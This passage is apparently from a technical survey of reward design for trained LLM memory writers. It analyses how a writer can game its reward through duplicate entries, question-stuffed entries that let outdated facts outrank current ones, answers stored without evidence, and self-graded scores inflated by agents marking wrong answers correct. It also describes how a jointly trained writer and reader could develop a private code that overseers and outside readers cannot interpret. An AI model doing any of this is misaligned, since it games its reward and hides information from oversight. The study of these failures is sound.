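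Systems often use simpler cut-offs. One of the interventions in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a study of simulated groups of language models, first removes the lower-priority memory from any retrieved pair with a similarity above 0.93. It then skips any memory with a similarity above 0.80 to one already selected. *MemX* keeps only one copy of identical texts. It also returns at most one entry for each combination of type and tags, but exempts entries without tags from this rule. A trained writer that chose its own tags could get round the rule by varying them or leaving them out.

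With varied retrieval, the writer still has an incentive to duplicate. It can store three paraphrases, and the retriever will pick whichever best matches the question. The gain from 0.4 to 0.62 remains, while the loss on other questions mostly disappears. Unless storage is penalized, a writer trained with such a retriever therefore has more reason to duplicate than before, which clutters the store even though the reader gets a better selection of entries from it.

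Merging removes the copies from the store. In *AIM* (2026), a memory framework for several users and agents, a language model compares each proposed entry with the existing ones. It creates a new entry if none has the same meaning, updates an entry that covers the topic but is out of date, and does nothing if the store already holds the content. Because the model judges meaning, it can recognise a paraphrase. But it reads the whole comparison set at once, which takes more compute as the store grows. It can also make mistakes, and wrongly merging two entries loses a fact, which is worse than the space wasted by a missed duplicate.

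### When repetition is useful

Important facts come up more than once in ordinary conversation, so a faithful store may contain duplicates. In *EverMemOS* (2026), six memory systems tested on LoCoMo still answered 12–20% of questions correctly when the retriever had found none of the sessions that annotators had marked as evidence. The paper's main explanation is that facts about identity, preferences and goals recur across sessions, so a later mention can substitute for the annotated one. Some correct answers were instead inferred from related facts.

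A second mention can also add information. If Ana says in March that she has stopped eating meat and says so again in October, the October entry shows that the fact is still current. A penalty on near-verbatim repeats across sessions would discourage the writer from adding that entry. The writer could put both dates in one entry, but only if it can edit the old one. *MemBuilder*'s updates keep the old entry beside the new one, so some repetition is built into its design.

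Counting similar pairs of entries is a first step toward showing that duplicates are specification gaming. One would also need to show that the extra entries add no date, source or detail, and that the writer produces more of them when they increase its reward.

### Training on retrieval counts

A duplicate entry earns its reward indirectly, by making a correct answer more likely. Some designs also use the number of times the retriever picks an entry as a separate signal. Shen and colleagues' *MemBuilder*, for example, gives fourfold weight to the most-retrieved section of its store.

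This weight multiplies the advantage, so training reinforces the text in that section after an above-average attempt and discourages it after a below-average one, four times as strongly in both cases. If a section dominates retrieval without affecting the answers, training therefore reinforces it as often as it discourages it, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Shen and colleagues tested weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, using ten of their fifty training dialogues. Accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 82.82% with no extra weight to 84.04% with a weight of 4, and larger weights lowered it again. The gain is about 24 of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, so establishing its size would require repeated training runs.

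Three graduate students also examined 100 training questions. In 95 cases, the most-retrieved section contained information that led directly to the correct answer. In two cases the answer relied on another section, and in three the writer had failed to store the relevant information. This supports using retrieval count to identify which section matters, but it doesn't show that each retrieved entry was useful. A section could also pass this check even if another section held the same fact.

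*CMI-Mem* uses the same factor of four, but its printed formula applies the factor to the reward. Wang and colleagues choose the most-retrieved section over a whole batch, so the factor is the same for every attempt. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so multiplying them all by four leaves the advantages unchanged. The factor can therefore affect training only if they apply it after normalisation.

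### Why a good proxy can fail under training

The 95% figure describes entries from a writer that was not rewarded for retrievals. Such a writer's only incentive to make an entry easy to retrieve is to help answer a question, so retrieval and usefulness tend to be correlated. Rewarding retrieval would change which entries the writer produces, and the correlation might not hold for the new ones.

Suppose a session comes with 20 questions. A specific entry, "Ana starts her job on 3 June", reaches the top-k for one of them and answers it. A broad entry, "Ana talked about her home, her job, her family and her health", reaches the top-k for ten and answers none. A reward of one point per retrieval gives the broad entry ten points and the specific entry one. If only 5% of the writer's entries are broad at first, retrieval count looks like an excellent proxy for how well entries answer questions.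 Training on that count then makes broad entries more common, which makes the proxy worse.

Broad entries are retrieved often because an embedding summarises a whole text in one list of numbers, so an entry that mentions four topics can be moderately close to questions about all of them. A specific entry on the right topic should usually rank higher, but with k at 10 or 20, a broad entry only has to be close enough to make the top k. *NEAR* (2026) studies a related problem, in which memories that share topics, people or events with the right one outrank it when the retriever relies on similarity alone. Its remedy compares each memory with its neighbours and gives more weight to what distinguishes it. This improved the average retrieval scores across nine embedding models without further training.

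*CMI-Mem* also penalizes generic entries. A filter lowers the reward when it finds stock phrases, such as "lifelong learner", in the user profile. The reader always receives the profile, so these phrases don't have to be retrieved. The penalty shows that the designers wanted to prevent vague entries, but it is weak evidence of whether a retrieval reward produces them.

Even if a few entries get most of the retrievals, the writer isn't necessarily gaming its reward. In *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) studied agents moving through artificial networks, with no trained memory writer. The most-used tenth of memories received 47.7% of all accesses when the agent moved at random and 43.8% when a language model chose its moves. For the random-movement experiments, they measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every memory gets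 equal use and approaches 1 when a single memory gets it all. The coefficient ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 with top-k retrieval and from 0.29 to 0.35 without retrieval.

In one type of network, adding retrieval raised the number of accesses to the most-used memory from 5 times the median to 38 times. Retrieval alone can strongly concentrate accesses, so a test for gaming would have to compare a trained writer's store with an untrained writer's, using the same retriever and the same questions.

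### Scores that follow an entry

Other systems attach a usefulness score to each stored entry and update it whenever the retriever picks that entry. None of the next three studies trains a language model, so none shows a memory writer learning to exploit such a score. But they show what a writer could exploit if a designer used the score as the writer's reward.

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a score called Memory Worth:

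$$\mathrm{MW}(m)=\frac{H^+(m)}{H^+(m)+H^-(m)}$$

H⁺(m) counts the successful tasks for which the retriever picked entry m, and H⁻(m) counts the failed ones. When the retriever picks several entries, they share the count for that task. An entry that has never been retrieved gets 0.5. Simsek calls the measure associational, meaning that it records how often an entry is present when a task succeeds, not whether it contributed to the success.

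Memory Worth works well when retrieval is random. In a simulation with 100 entries of known usefulness, eight of them drawn at random for each task, its rank correlation with true usefulness reached 0.89 after 10,000 tasks. Simsek then made 30 of the entries specialists, which were highly useful but drawn only for hard tasks that usually failed. The correlation fell to −0.33, so the score tended to rank more useful entries below less useful ones. Restricting the analysis to hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14. A model rewarded by this score would earn more by writing entries for easy tasks than for hard ones.

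Another simulation paired a useful entry (true value 0.90) with a nearly useless one (0.05). When the retriever always picked them together, both ended with a score of about 0.49. A clear gap between their scores appeared only when the retriever picked the useful entry alone in at least 30% of tasks. In a small test with real sentences and embedding retrieval, an entry on reversing Python lists and a related entry that didn't help with reversing them also received the same score, 0.77.

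Duplicates are an extreme case of this problem. The retriever tends to pick a copy whenever it picks the original, so both earn the same score, and a rule that deletes low-scoring entries will keep both.

Simsek tested whether high-scoring entries would attract more retrievals and rise further in a runaway loop. When the simulated retriever favoured high scores, the correlation between score and true usefulness stayed at about 0.90. Entries retrieved too often also met more failures, which lowered their scores. The simulation kept each entry's usefulness fixed, so it does not show what would happen if a writer were adding new entries designed to score well.

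### The memory-reward trap

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, examine agents that store records of past attempts at tasks. In the usual method, every record that the retriever picks has its score Q moved towards the reward r for the new task:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r-Q)$$

Here α is the learning rate. All the retrieved records receive the same r, whichever of them helped.

Yang and colleagues define three average rewards for a record: μ on tasks where the retriever picks it, v¹ if it were forced into the prompt, and v⁰ if it were kept out. The record's contribution is v¹ − v⁰. A record is in the *memory-reward trap* when its contribution is zero or negative but μ is higher than v⁰. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time without a record and 58% with it, but the retriever tends to pick the record for easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The record's score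 then rises towards 0.80, even though the record slightly lowers the agent's success rate.

More data doesn't fix this. If the score is the average reward over n retrievals and σ² is the variance of those rewards, its expected squared error as an estimate of v¹ is

$$(\mu - v^1)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second term shrinks as retrievals increase, but the first stays the same. In the example, the score remains 0.22 too high however often the retriever picks the record.

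Yang and colleagues ran a ten-round stress test on operating-system tasks, with noise filling 10% of the initial store. MemRL, an earlier system, has a separate score for every record, and its second version adds a bonus for rarely tried records.

| Method | Success in round 10 | Average upward updates to noisy records | Noise in final store |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
| MemRL with exploration bonus | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
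| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

Trying more records gave the noisy ones more chances to be part of a success. The fall in noise from 10% to about 1% may not mean that MemRL removed any noise, because the growth in records alone would dilute it to 1% if every round added as many records as the first.

RoMeRL limits the problem by keeping at most four records per task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most recent failure, and an earlier failure with a high score. A new record replaces the old one in its slot and inherits the old one's score, so it starts with credit it didn't earn. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on the outcome of the whole task and doesn't fully separate one record's contribution from another's.

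*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) uses a more direct remedy, which is to change what the retriever passes on and observe the effect. If the system sometimes withholds an entry it would normally use, it can compare results with and without that entry. Entries that never surface are a harder problem because they have no record of success or failure. Mem0, for example, is a memory system that shows its manager model only the top-ranked existing entries when new content arrives. In a replay of Mem0, 18 required entries never surfaced. Their median rank was 139 out of 291, too low to be reached by showing the manager somewhat more entries.

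### When the agent grades itself

All these scores assume that the system knows whether it succeeded. In training, a reference answer can settle that, but in ordinary use there is often none, so the agent or a similar model grades the work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, asked models to answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The way answers were checked differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

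A wrong entry with a high score does more damage when the score affects retrieval. Suppose the chance of picking an entry is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the entry's score and a lower T favours high scores more strongly. Asadolahi and colleagues show that raising the scores of wrong entries by b can multiply their share of retrievals by up to e^(b/T). With b = 1 and T = 0.5, that is a factor of 7.4. Even when the score doesn't affect retrieval, an agent may trust an entry more if it sees a high score beside it.

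Having another model, GPT-5.4, regrade the entries raised the correlation between the stored scores and the truth only from 0.22 to 0.32, because its errors resembled the original ones. Checking the entries against retrieved evidence raised the correlation to 0.81.

Asadolahi and colleagues also used the 1,534 questions of the BIRD benchmark to test an agent that writes database queries and reuses its past attempts. It answered 52.4% correctly without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory, so the memory helped slightly even with inflated scores. They then lowered the score of any past query that failed to run, returned nothing where the question expected an answer, or used a name that did not appear in the question. This change alone raised accuracy to 56.9%.

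## Wording entries to match expected questions

A writer can also raise its reward by wording its entries like the questions it expects, without storing extra facts or copies. The retriever compares the text of a question with that of each entry, but it doesn't check whether an entry is true or current. Two entries that state the same fact can therefore rank far apart, and an outdated entry worded like the question can outrank a correct one.

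### How an outdated entry wins under BM25

BM25 scores an entry m against a question q by adding up one term for each word t in the question:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(m,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,m)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,m)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|m|}{L}\right)}$$

Here f(t, m) is the number of times the word occurs in the entry, |m| is the entry's length in words and L is the average length. The constant k₁ controls how much each repetition adds, and b controls how strongly length counts. Common values are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. IDF measures how rare the word is. If n_t of the N entries in the store contain it, then

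$$\mathrm{IDF}(t)=\ln\!\left(\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}+1\right)$$

Suppose a store holds 100 entries averaging eight words each, and someone asks, "Where does Ana live?" Ana's name occurs in 80 entries, so its IDF is only 0.23. The words "where", "does" and "live" occur in four entries each and have an IDF of 3.11.

| Entry | Status | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lives in Porto | outdated | 0.29 |
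| Where does Ana live? Ana lives in Porto | outdated | 9.65 |
| Ana moved to Lisbon in May | current | 0.25 |
| Where does Ana live? Ana moved to Lisbon in May | current | 8.76 |

Adding the question multiplies the Porto entry's score by more than 30 without changing what it states about Ana. If the store also contains the plain entry about Lisbon, the outdated Porto entry scores 9.65 and the Lisbon entry scores 0.25. Raising k may not help, because the Lisbon entry matches the question only on "Ana", as most of the store does, so dozens of other entries have similar scores. If the Lisbon entry misses the top-k, the reader can't apply a rule to prefer the most recent memory, because it never receives the conflicting entry.

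Many search tools drop common words such as "where" and reduce "lives" to "live", which narrows the gap between the two entries. The question then becomes "Ana live", and the Lisbon entry still matches only one of those words. Even "Ana lives in Lisbon" would lose to the Porto entry by about 15%, because the Porto entry now contains both words twice. People who stuff web pages with search terms exploit the same property.

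The writer could avoid the problem by deleting the Porto entry or moving the question to the Lisbon entry, but only if it can edit what it wrote earlier.

### Embedding retrieval has similar weaknesses

An entry that contains the question will usually have an embedding close to the question's, whatever else it contains. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested other features of wording by comparing retrievers' scores for pairs of documents that differed in one feature, using 250 questions per feature. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, used the question's exact spelling, repeated the name of its subject, or put the relevant sentence first.

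In one pair, the question asks who published *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document repeats the title three times and adds that the game received mixed reviews. The other names Ubisoft as the publisher but surrounds that sentence with unrelated text. The retrievers preferred the document without the answer. When Fayyaz and colleagues combined several such features, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Language models that received the preferred documents performed 34% worse than with no documents.

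By the same logic, an entry that mentions Ana's home three times but never names the city could outrank one that names it in the third sentence. The experiments used encyclopedia text and retrievers such as Contriever and Dragon+, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a store of personal notes.

What an embedding model learned in training can also affect the ranking. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on passages that differed only in the answer they named. The retrievers tended to rank a passage higher when they rated its answer as likely, even if the passage stated the wrong relation. If this holds for personal facts, "Ana visited Lisbon" could outrank "Ana lives in Alcochete" when someone asks where she lives, because Lisbon is the likelier answer.

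### Adding questions to a true entry

Search engineers have long added likely questions to documents to make them easier to find, a technique called document expansion. *Document Expansion by Query Prediction* (2019) introduced a version called doc2query, in which a model trained on pairs of queries and relevant documents predicts ten queries for each document. The system appends these to the document and searches the longer text with BM25. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, reports that predicted queries raised one ranking score from 0.156 to 0.194, and to 0.214 with a stronger prediction model. These figures come from a search that also added terms to the user's query.

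A memory writer that adds expected questions to a true, current entry doesn't make the store more accurate, but it makes an accurate fact easier to find. The designer wants that too, so the extra reward is justified as long as users ask such questions. Expansion becomes a fault when the entry doesn't answer the added question, or when the fact changes and the old question remains, as in the Porto example. A filter can catch the first error. *Doc2Query--* (2023) compares filtered with unfiltered expansion, starting from 80 predicted queries per passage. The second error occurs only in stores that change over time, and the writer has to correct it whenever it updates a fact.

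### Storing an answer without its evidence

A writer can go further and work out the answer in advance. Suppose Ana mentions trips to Madrid, Paris and Rome in different sessions. The entry "Ana has taken three trips this year" answers a question about the number of trips, so the reader doesn't have to find and count three entries. But if the writer keeps only that total, the reader can't tell whether Ana has been to Paris. When she mentions Rome again, the writer can't tell whether this is a fourth trip. Neither can use the store to check whether the total is right.

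Storing ready-made answers does no harm if the evidence for them is stored too. In *MemBuilder*, Shen and colleagues let the writer merge related events into a conclusion that covers a range of dates, but the original events remain in the store and the conclusion refers to them. The reader then has less reasoning to do and can still check the conclusion against the events.

In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) train one model to write notes and another to adapt them for whichever language model will use them next. One common failure they observed in the trained writer is that it can "copy a final-answer statement into memory". They recommend that it favour neutral evidence over conclusions. In their example of a good note, the question is which of two films has the younger director. The note gives the directors' birth years, 1965 and 1966, and leaves the comparison to the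 reader.

The training method could encourage this failure. For each question, Yang and colleagues sample ten attempts, keep the top 30% by final reward and train the models to imitate them. An attempt that copies a correct answer into memory can pass this filter as easily as one that stores good evidence. They don't report how often copying happened or whether training made it more common. Their memory also lasts for only one question, which the system knows from the start, whereas a writer that works between sessions has to predict the question.

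### Learning the habits of a question generator

Questions are easier to predict when they all come from one source. Before training *MemBuilder*'s memory writer, Shen and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus write five questions for each of about 2,400 sessions. The memory writer's input doesn't include these questions, but training uses each session five times, with eight attempts each time, so the same five questions determine the rewards for 40 attempts.

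The prompt for these questions is specific, which makes the questions predictable:

| Rule for the generator | What a writer could learn |
|---|---|
| Use "I", "me" and "my" | Word entries from the user's point of view |
| Include names, dates, places, events or products | Put those details in every entry |
| Ask for concrete facts with one clear answer | Leave out moods, reasons and doubts |
| Aim for 50% on the current session, 30% across sessions and 20% on time | Work out totals and intervals in advance |

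The prompt gives "How do I feel about my job?" as an example of a question to avoid. Suppose Ana says she starts at the Setúbal office on 3 June and is nervous because her last manager humiliated her in meetings. One attempt stores the date and the number of weeks until she starts, while another stores the date and the reason for her nerves. If the reader answers all five questions correctly from the first store but miscounts the weeks from the second, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. Training then favours the first attempt, which left out the reason, although an assistant would need it if Ana later asked for help preparing for her first team meeting.

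The generator also sees the 20 earlier memories that best match the new session, and it uses them to write questions that span several sessions. A fact missing from those memories can't appear in such a question unless Ana mentions it again, so leaving a fact out early tends not to lower the reward later.

Shen and colleagues do not test whether their writer picked up any of these habits, but their results on other benchmarks suggest that its learning was not very narrow. They trained it only on conversations from LongMemEval, which consists of chats between users and an assistant. Compared with imitation alone, reinforcement learning raised accuracy there from 84.25% to 85.75%. The gain was larger or about the same on two benchmarks not used in training: accuracy rose from 81.74% to 84.23% on LoCoMo and from 91.67% to 93.14% on PerLTQA. LoCoMo consists of conversations between two people,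 so the gain didn't depend on the format of the training chats. However, both benchmarks consist largely of questions about facts and events, so they provide little evidence about uses of memory that the generator's rules exclude.

### Adapting memory to simulated questions on purpose

Some researchers regard fitting the memory to expected questions as the goal. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Conversational Agents via Task-Oriented Adversarial Memory Adaptation* that memory systems prepare notes without regard to how they will be used. Answering questions about time requires dates, and answering questions that combine several facts requires links between events. They compare their method to how people consolidate their knowledge of a subject by doing exercises.

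The method, AMA, uses prompted language models and no reinforcement learning. One model writes questions and answers about a session. A second tries to answer the questions from the memory and describes what went wrong. A third then adds the missing facts and revises the instructions for writing later entries.

In one example, a dancer called Jon says he has been "rehearsing hard and working on business plans" and has found it stressful. The memory left this out until a simulated question exposed the gap, and AMA added that Jon is rehearsing hard and working on business plans. The addition is true and makes the memory more complete, as a designer would want. But the new entry matches the reference answer almost word for word and leaves out the stress, because the question assumed he was stressed and asked only about the work.

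On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, AMA raised the average F1 of a memory system called Nemori from 49.92 to 52.44. When Deng and colleagues removed the instructions that steer the simulated questions towards the task, the score fell to 50.87, so more than half of the gain depended on those instructions. The number of questions mattered much less. Another system, LightMem, scored 46.94 without AMA, and 47.35, 47.22 and 47.39 with one, three and ten questions per session.

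The case for tailoring memory to expected questions is strongest when the designer knows what users will ask. A booking assistant needs dates and destinations, so a memory that favours them works as intended. A general assistant has no such list, so the same tailoring could leave out things its users need.

### Rewarding what an entry adds

In *CMI-Mem*, Wang and colleagues argue that a reward based only on questions can't produce a memory for general use. The reward depends on the memory, the questions sampled and the model that answers them, so information outside the training questions may receive little or no reward even if it would help with a later summary or recommendation. Asking questions after every session gives the memory writer earlier feedback on which edits helped, but the reward still depends on which questions are generated. More questions don't guarantee coverage either,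 because synthetic questions mostly ask for explicit facts, while in ordinary conversation a passing remark can make an old memory relevant without anyone asking for it.

They keep the question reward, because information that is new may still be useless. To it they add their score for what a new entry shares with the session beyond what the store already holds, a quantity called conditional mutual information. The system estimates this from embeddings. Let e_C be the embedding of the session, e_m that of the new entry, and M a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of a few recent or similar entries in the store. The system removes from e_C the part that those entries can account for:

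$$r_C = e_C - M^{\top}(MM^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}M\,e_C$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. It does the same to e_m to get r_m, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two remainders, with negative values set to zero:

$$s=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r_C\cdot r_m}{\lVert r_C\rVert\,\lVert r_m\rVert}\right)$$

Take a store with one entry, "Ana lives in Porto", and a session in which Ana mentions Porto and her move to Lisbon. To keep the arithmetic simple, give the embeddings three dimensions and ignore λ:

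| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the session | Remainder | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored entry: Ana lives in Porto | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | none | none |
| The session | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.00 | (0, 0.8, 0) | none |
| New entry: Ana's home is in Porto | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.58 | (0, 0, 0.28) | 0 |
| New entry: Ana has moved to Lisbon | (0.6, 0.32, 0.73) | 0.62 | (0, 0.32, 0.73) | 0.40 |

The two new entries are about equally similar to the session. Once the system removes what the store already covers, only the entry about Lisbon scores above zero.

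The reward doesn't simply rise with s. Wang and colleagues convert the score with a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 0.35:

$$\tilde{s}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-0.35)^2}{2\times 0.15^2}\right)$$

The Lisbon entry gets 0.95 and the repeated Porto entry 0.07. An entry that copied the whole session would score 1, which the curve reduces almost to zero. The curve therefore discourages verbatim copying as well as repetition, which the separate duplicate penalties also target. But a good entry with s = 0.8 would get 0.01, less than the repeated one.

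The final reward, before smaller penalties, is 0.3 times the converted score plus 0.7 times the share of questions answered correctly. For an edit to an existing entry, the system uses the difference between the new text's score and the old text's. It may have trouble detecting corrections, because "the gold level needs 120 stars" and "the gold level needs 125 stars" probably have almost the same embedding. A high score also doesn't show that an entry is true, since an invented detail on the right topic can resemble the session too.

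### What the information reward changed

Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B with each reward and tested them on 400 LongMemEval questions. The complete system also retrieves source turns, so the reader gets each retrieved entry along with the original conversation behind it. The last column gives the number of correct answers to questions that depend on the user's preferences, calculated from the published percentages.

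| Reward in training | Source turns | Overall accuracy | Preference questions correct (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 53.25% | 19 |
| None | yes | 55.00% | 17 |
| Questions only | no | 56.50% | 16 |
| Questions only | yes | 53.25% | 11 |
| Information only | no | 45.00% | 16 |
| Both | no | 67.00% | 19 |
| Both | yes | 68.50% | 23 |

Accuracy was 56.5% with the question reward alone, 45.0% with the information reward alone and 67.0% with both. None of these three versions retrieved source turns, so that feature can't explain the differences between them. The information reward alone did worse than no training, which shows that it too is a poor training signal on its own. In the complete system, giving it a larger share of the combined reward also lowered accuracy, to 63.0% at a weight of 0.5 and 59.5% at 0.7.

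Results on the preference questions come closest to showing that a question reward narrows what a writer keeps. Wang and colleagues generated their training questions by *MemBuilder*'s protocol, which rules out opinions. Training on those questions alone lowered the number of correct preference answers from 19 to 16 without source turns and from 17 to 11 with them. In one case, a user asks for tips on keeping the kitchen clean. The writer trained on questions alone had reduced the user's profile to a single line about working in education, while the writer trained on both rewards had recorded an interest in cooking. The lower scores are consistent with narrowing, but 27 preference questions are too few to confirm it.

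Adding the information reward produced 42 more correct answers, including 22 on questions about time, nine on questions that combine sessions, and only three on preferences. The generator already asks the first two kinds of question. This suggests that the information reward mainly helped the writer learn what the questions were already testing, perhaps because it scores each edit separately instead of giving the whole session one score. Wang and colleagues also mention this benefit but treat it as secondary to reducing the dependence on particular questions.

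Their case studies also suggest that the writer trained on questions alone learned too little from its questions. In one case, the system using that writer was asked how much money a user had raised for charity and answered $1,750 instead of $3,750. The writer had stored three near-identical entries on fundraising strategy and lost some of the amounts. A writer that had learned the question generator's habits too well should have kept the amounts and dropped the general advice. However, the comparison uses writers from different training steps (50 for questions alone, 20 for both rewards), and the five published cases are ones where the two systems disagreed.

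Adding the second reward helped least on questions about updated facts. The writer trained on both rewards answered 39 of these 61 questions correctly, against 38 for the writer trained on questions alone. In one case, a user corrected the number of stars needed for a coffee-shop reward from 125 to 120. The writer trained on both rewards recorded the correction, while the other kept the old figure.

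### Transfer to other tasks

If the information reward makes memory more reusable, it should help most on tasks unlike the training questions. Wang and colleagues tested this on MemoryAgentBench, which includes summarising, recommending films, labelling new items from earlier examples and replacing outdated facts. With a 4-billion-parameter model, CMI-Mem scored 46.2, compared with 35.1 for their version of *MemBuilder*, which was trained on questions alone.

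The 11.1-point gap is between two whole systems, and only CMI-Mem retrieves source turns. Given how the benchmark averages its categories, 9.9 of those points come from the labelling tasks, where CMI-Mem scored 83.6 and the *MemBuilder* version scored 4.2. These tasks depend on the exact wording of earlier examples, which source turns preserve and summaries lose. When Wang and colleagues prompted large models to write the memories, without training them, adding source turns raised the labelling score from 43.6 to 87.0 with one model and from 53.6 to 84.4 with another.

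The *MemBuilder* version was also a weak baseline because it skipped the initial stage of imitating a stronger model. Shen and colleagues had found that stage essential. Their own writer scored 62.75% on LongMemEval without it and 85.75% with it. Memory-R1, another writer trained on question answers, scored 42.3 on MemoryAgentBench at the same model size, much closer to CMI-Mem's 46.2.

With 8-billion-parameter models, CMI-Mem scored 56.7 against 51.7 for the *MemBuilder* version and led in all four task categories. This comparison is fairer because the *MemBuilder* version no longer failed at labelling, but source turns could still account for the whole 5.0-point lead, since they added between 2.1 and 7.2 points overall in the prompted systems. To isolate the effect of the information reward, researchers would have to run the LongMemEval ablation on MemoryAgentBench as well.

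### Varied and hidden questions

The obvious remedy is to make the questions harder to predict. Hiding them until the writer has finished is necessary but not enough, because the writer can still learn what kinds of questions the generator tends to produce.

Varying the wording of the test queries reduces the reward for matching an entry to one phrasing. Suppose an entry that contains the expected question reaches the top-k 95% of the time when the query uses exactly those words, but 50% of the time for other wordings. A plainly worded entry reaches it 70% of the time for any wording. The matched entry earns more if the designer tests only the expected wording. If the designer averages the reward over that wording and four others, the matched entry's rate falls to 59% and the plain entry earns more.

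Fresh questions widen coverage. If a session contains 40 facts and the generator picks five at random, each fact has a 12.5% chance of affecting the reward. Repeating the same five questions in every pass leaves that figure unchanged. Drawing a new five in each of five passes raises it to

$$1-(1-0.125)^5\approx 49\%$$

This would be affordable. Shen and colleagues spent $70 generating their 12,000 questions and $581 answering and judging them in one training run. Generating five fresh sets would cost about $350, and the cost of answering and judging would stay roughly the same.

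The calculation assumes that the generator might choose any fact. If its instructions exclude feelings, the chance of a question about Ana's nerves is zero in every pass. Using several generators with different instructions, or questions written by people, would help with exclusions that somebody has noticed. It would help less with exclusions that all the question writers share, and different language models given similar instructions may well share many.

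Some requests depend on memory without asking about the past. If Ana asks for a restaurant near her new office, the assistant needs the entry that says she has stopped eating meat. A designer can cover this case by scoring the recommendation instead of a factual answer, but has to anticipate the case first.

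## Writers and retrievers trained together

In the examples so far, the retriever and the reader stayed fixed while the writer learned. The writer could exploit their biases, such as BM25's higher scores for entries that repeat the question, but it couldn't change them. If the retriever or the reader is trained too, it and the writer can develop behaviors that neither had before. This is called *co-adaptation*, where jointly trained components adjust to each other, so that they work well together but less well with other components.

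### A code that only the trained pair understands

Suppose Ana lives in either Lisbon or Porto, with equal probability, and the writer can store only one word, "blue" or "green". The reader sees the word and names a city. In code A, blue means Lisbon and green means Porto. Code B is the reverse. Let w be the probability that the writer uses code A, and r the probability that the reader interprets the word by code A. With a reward of 1 for the right city, the expected reward is

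$$S = wr + (1-w)(1-r)$$

Before training, w and r are both 0.5, so the words mean nothing and S is 0.5. If the reader is fixed, S changes with w at the rate 2r − 1. The writer therefore cannot change S when r is frozen at 0.5, and can raise it to at most 0.55 when the reader leans slightly towards code A, with r frozen at 0.55. If the reader learns as well, S also changes with r at the rate 2w − 1. A slight lean by either the writer or the reader then pushes the other in the same direction, and training drives both towards the same code.

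| | Reader trained on code A | Reader trained on code B | Outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer using code A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Writer using code B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trained pair scores 1 with either code. An outside reader has to guess, so it does no better than chance.

Language models already share a language, which makes this outcome less likely. Almost any reader can interpret "Ana lives in Lisbon", so a pair that already scores 1 with plain entries gains nothing from a code. A code scores higher when plain wording reduces the reward, for example through a length penalty that subtracts 0.05 for a full sentence and nothing for a single letter. An abrupt switch would fail because the reader would have to guess at first, but the pair could shift gradually, from "Ana lives in Lisbon" to "Ana: Lisbon" to "A: L", if the reader learned each abbreviation before the next one appeared.

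A trainable retriever can also learn a code. If the writer starts every entry about someone's home with the same odd tag, the retriever can learn to fetch entries with that tag for questions about where someone lives. Jointly trained image-translation networks have learned to hide information in the images they produce, but there is no known case of a memory writer and the models trained with it doing anything similar.

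### Which parts learn

In *Mem-α*, Wang and colleagues train only the writer, so no partner can learn a new code. In *Memory-R1*, Yan and colleagues train the writer against a frozen reader and train the reader separately. The reader receives 60 entries per question and learns to pick out the relevant ones before answering. If the reader is trained on entries from the trained writer, it can learn that writer's habits, but the writer can't develop new habits in response.

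*Madeleine* (Shi, 2026) trains the retriever instead of the writer. It stores conversation turns word for word and updates only the part of the retriever that encodes the question.

*MemLife* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several training arrangements. Its writer turns video from wearable cameras into text entries, one for each 30-second segment, and its reader searches these entries over several rounds to answer questions about the wearer's life. In the main version, only the writer learns. At the start of each pass through the training data, the system records the searches that the frozen reader makes while answering the questions. It then replays those searches to check whether each new candidate entry would come up. The writer's reward depends on this check and on whether the entry is true to the video and contains the facts needed to answer the questions.

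Xiong and colleagues' results show how a writer can adapt to a retriever and reader that never change. The training questions were in the first person, such as "Where did I put my passport?" On test questions in that form, training the writer raised accuracy by 3.85 points on one dataset and 3.80 on another. When they reworded the same questions in the third person and left the memories unchanged, the gains fell to 0.32 and 1.40 points. With neutral wording, the gains were 1.60 and 2.00 points. Part of the improvement therefore depended on the questions' wording.

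### Systems that train both sides

Several 2026 projects train the writing and retrieval of memories together. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) trains agents that condense a conversation at different levels of detail along with agents that retrieve the results. *All-in-One Memory* trains retrieval, writing, filtering and the decision to stop under one objective, with a learned reward for intermediate steps. The system also did well on tasks beyond conversational questions, which would be unlikely if its memories relied on a code tied to the training questions.

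*Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) trains a planner and a trigger on rewards that span several sessions. In its formal model, the planner makes a yes-or-no choice and the trigger picks one of N memories or none. These choices leave little room for an invented vocabulary, though the planner's selection of memories to keep could still become a signal to the trigger.

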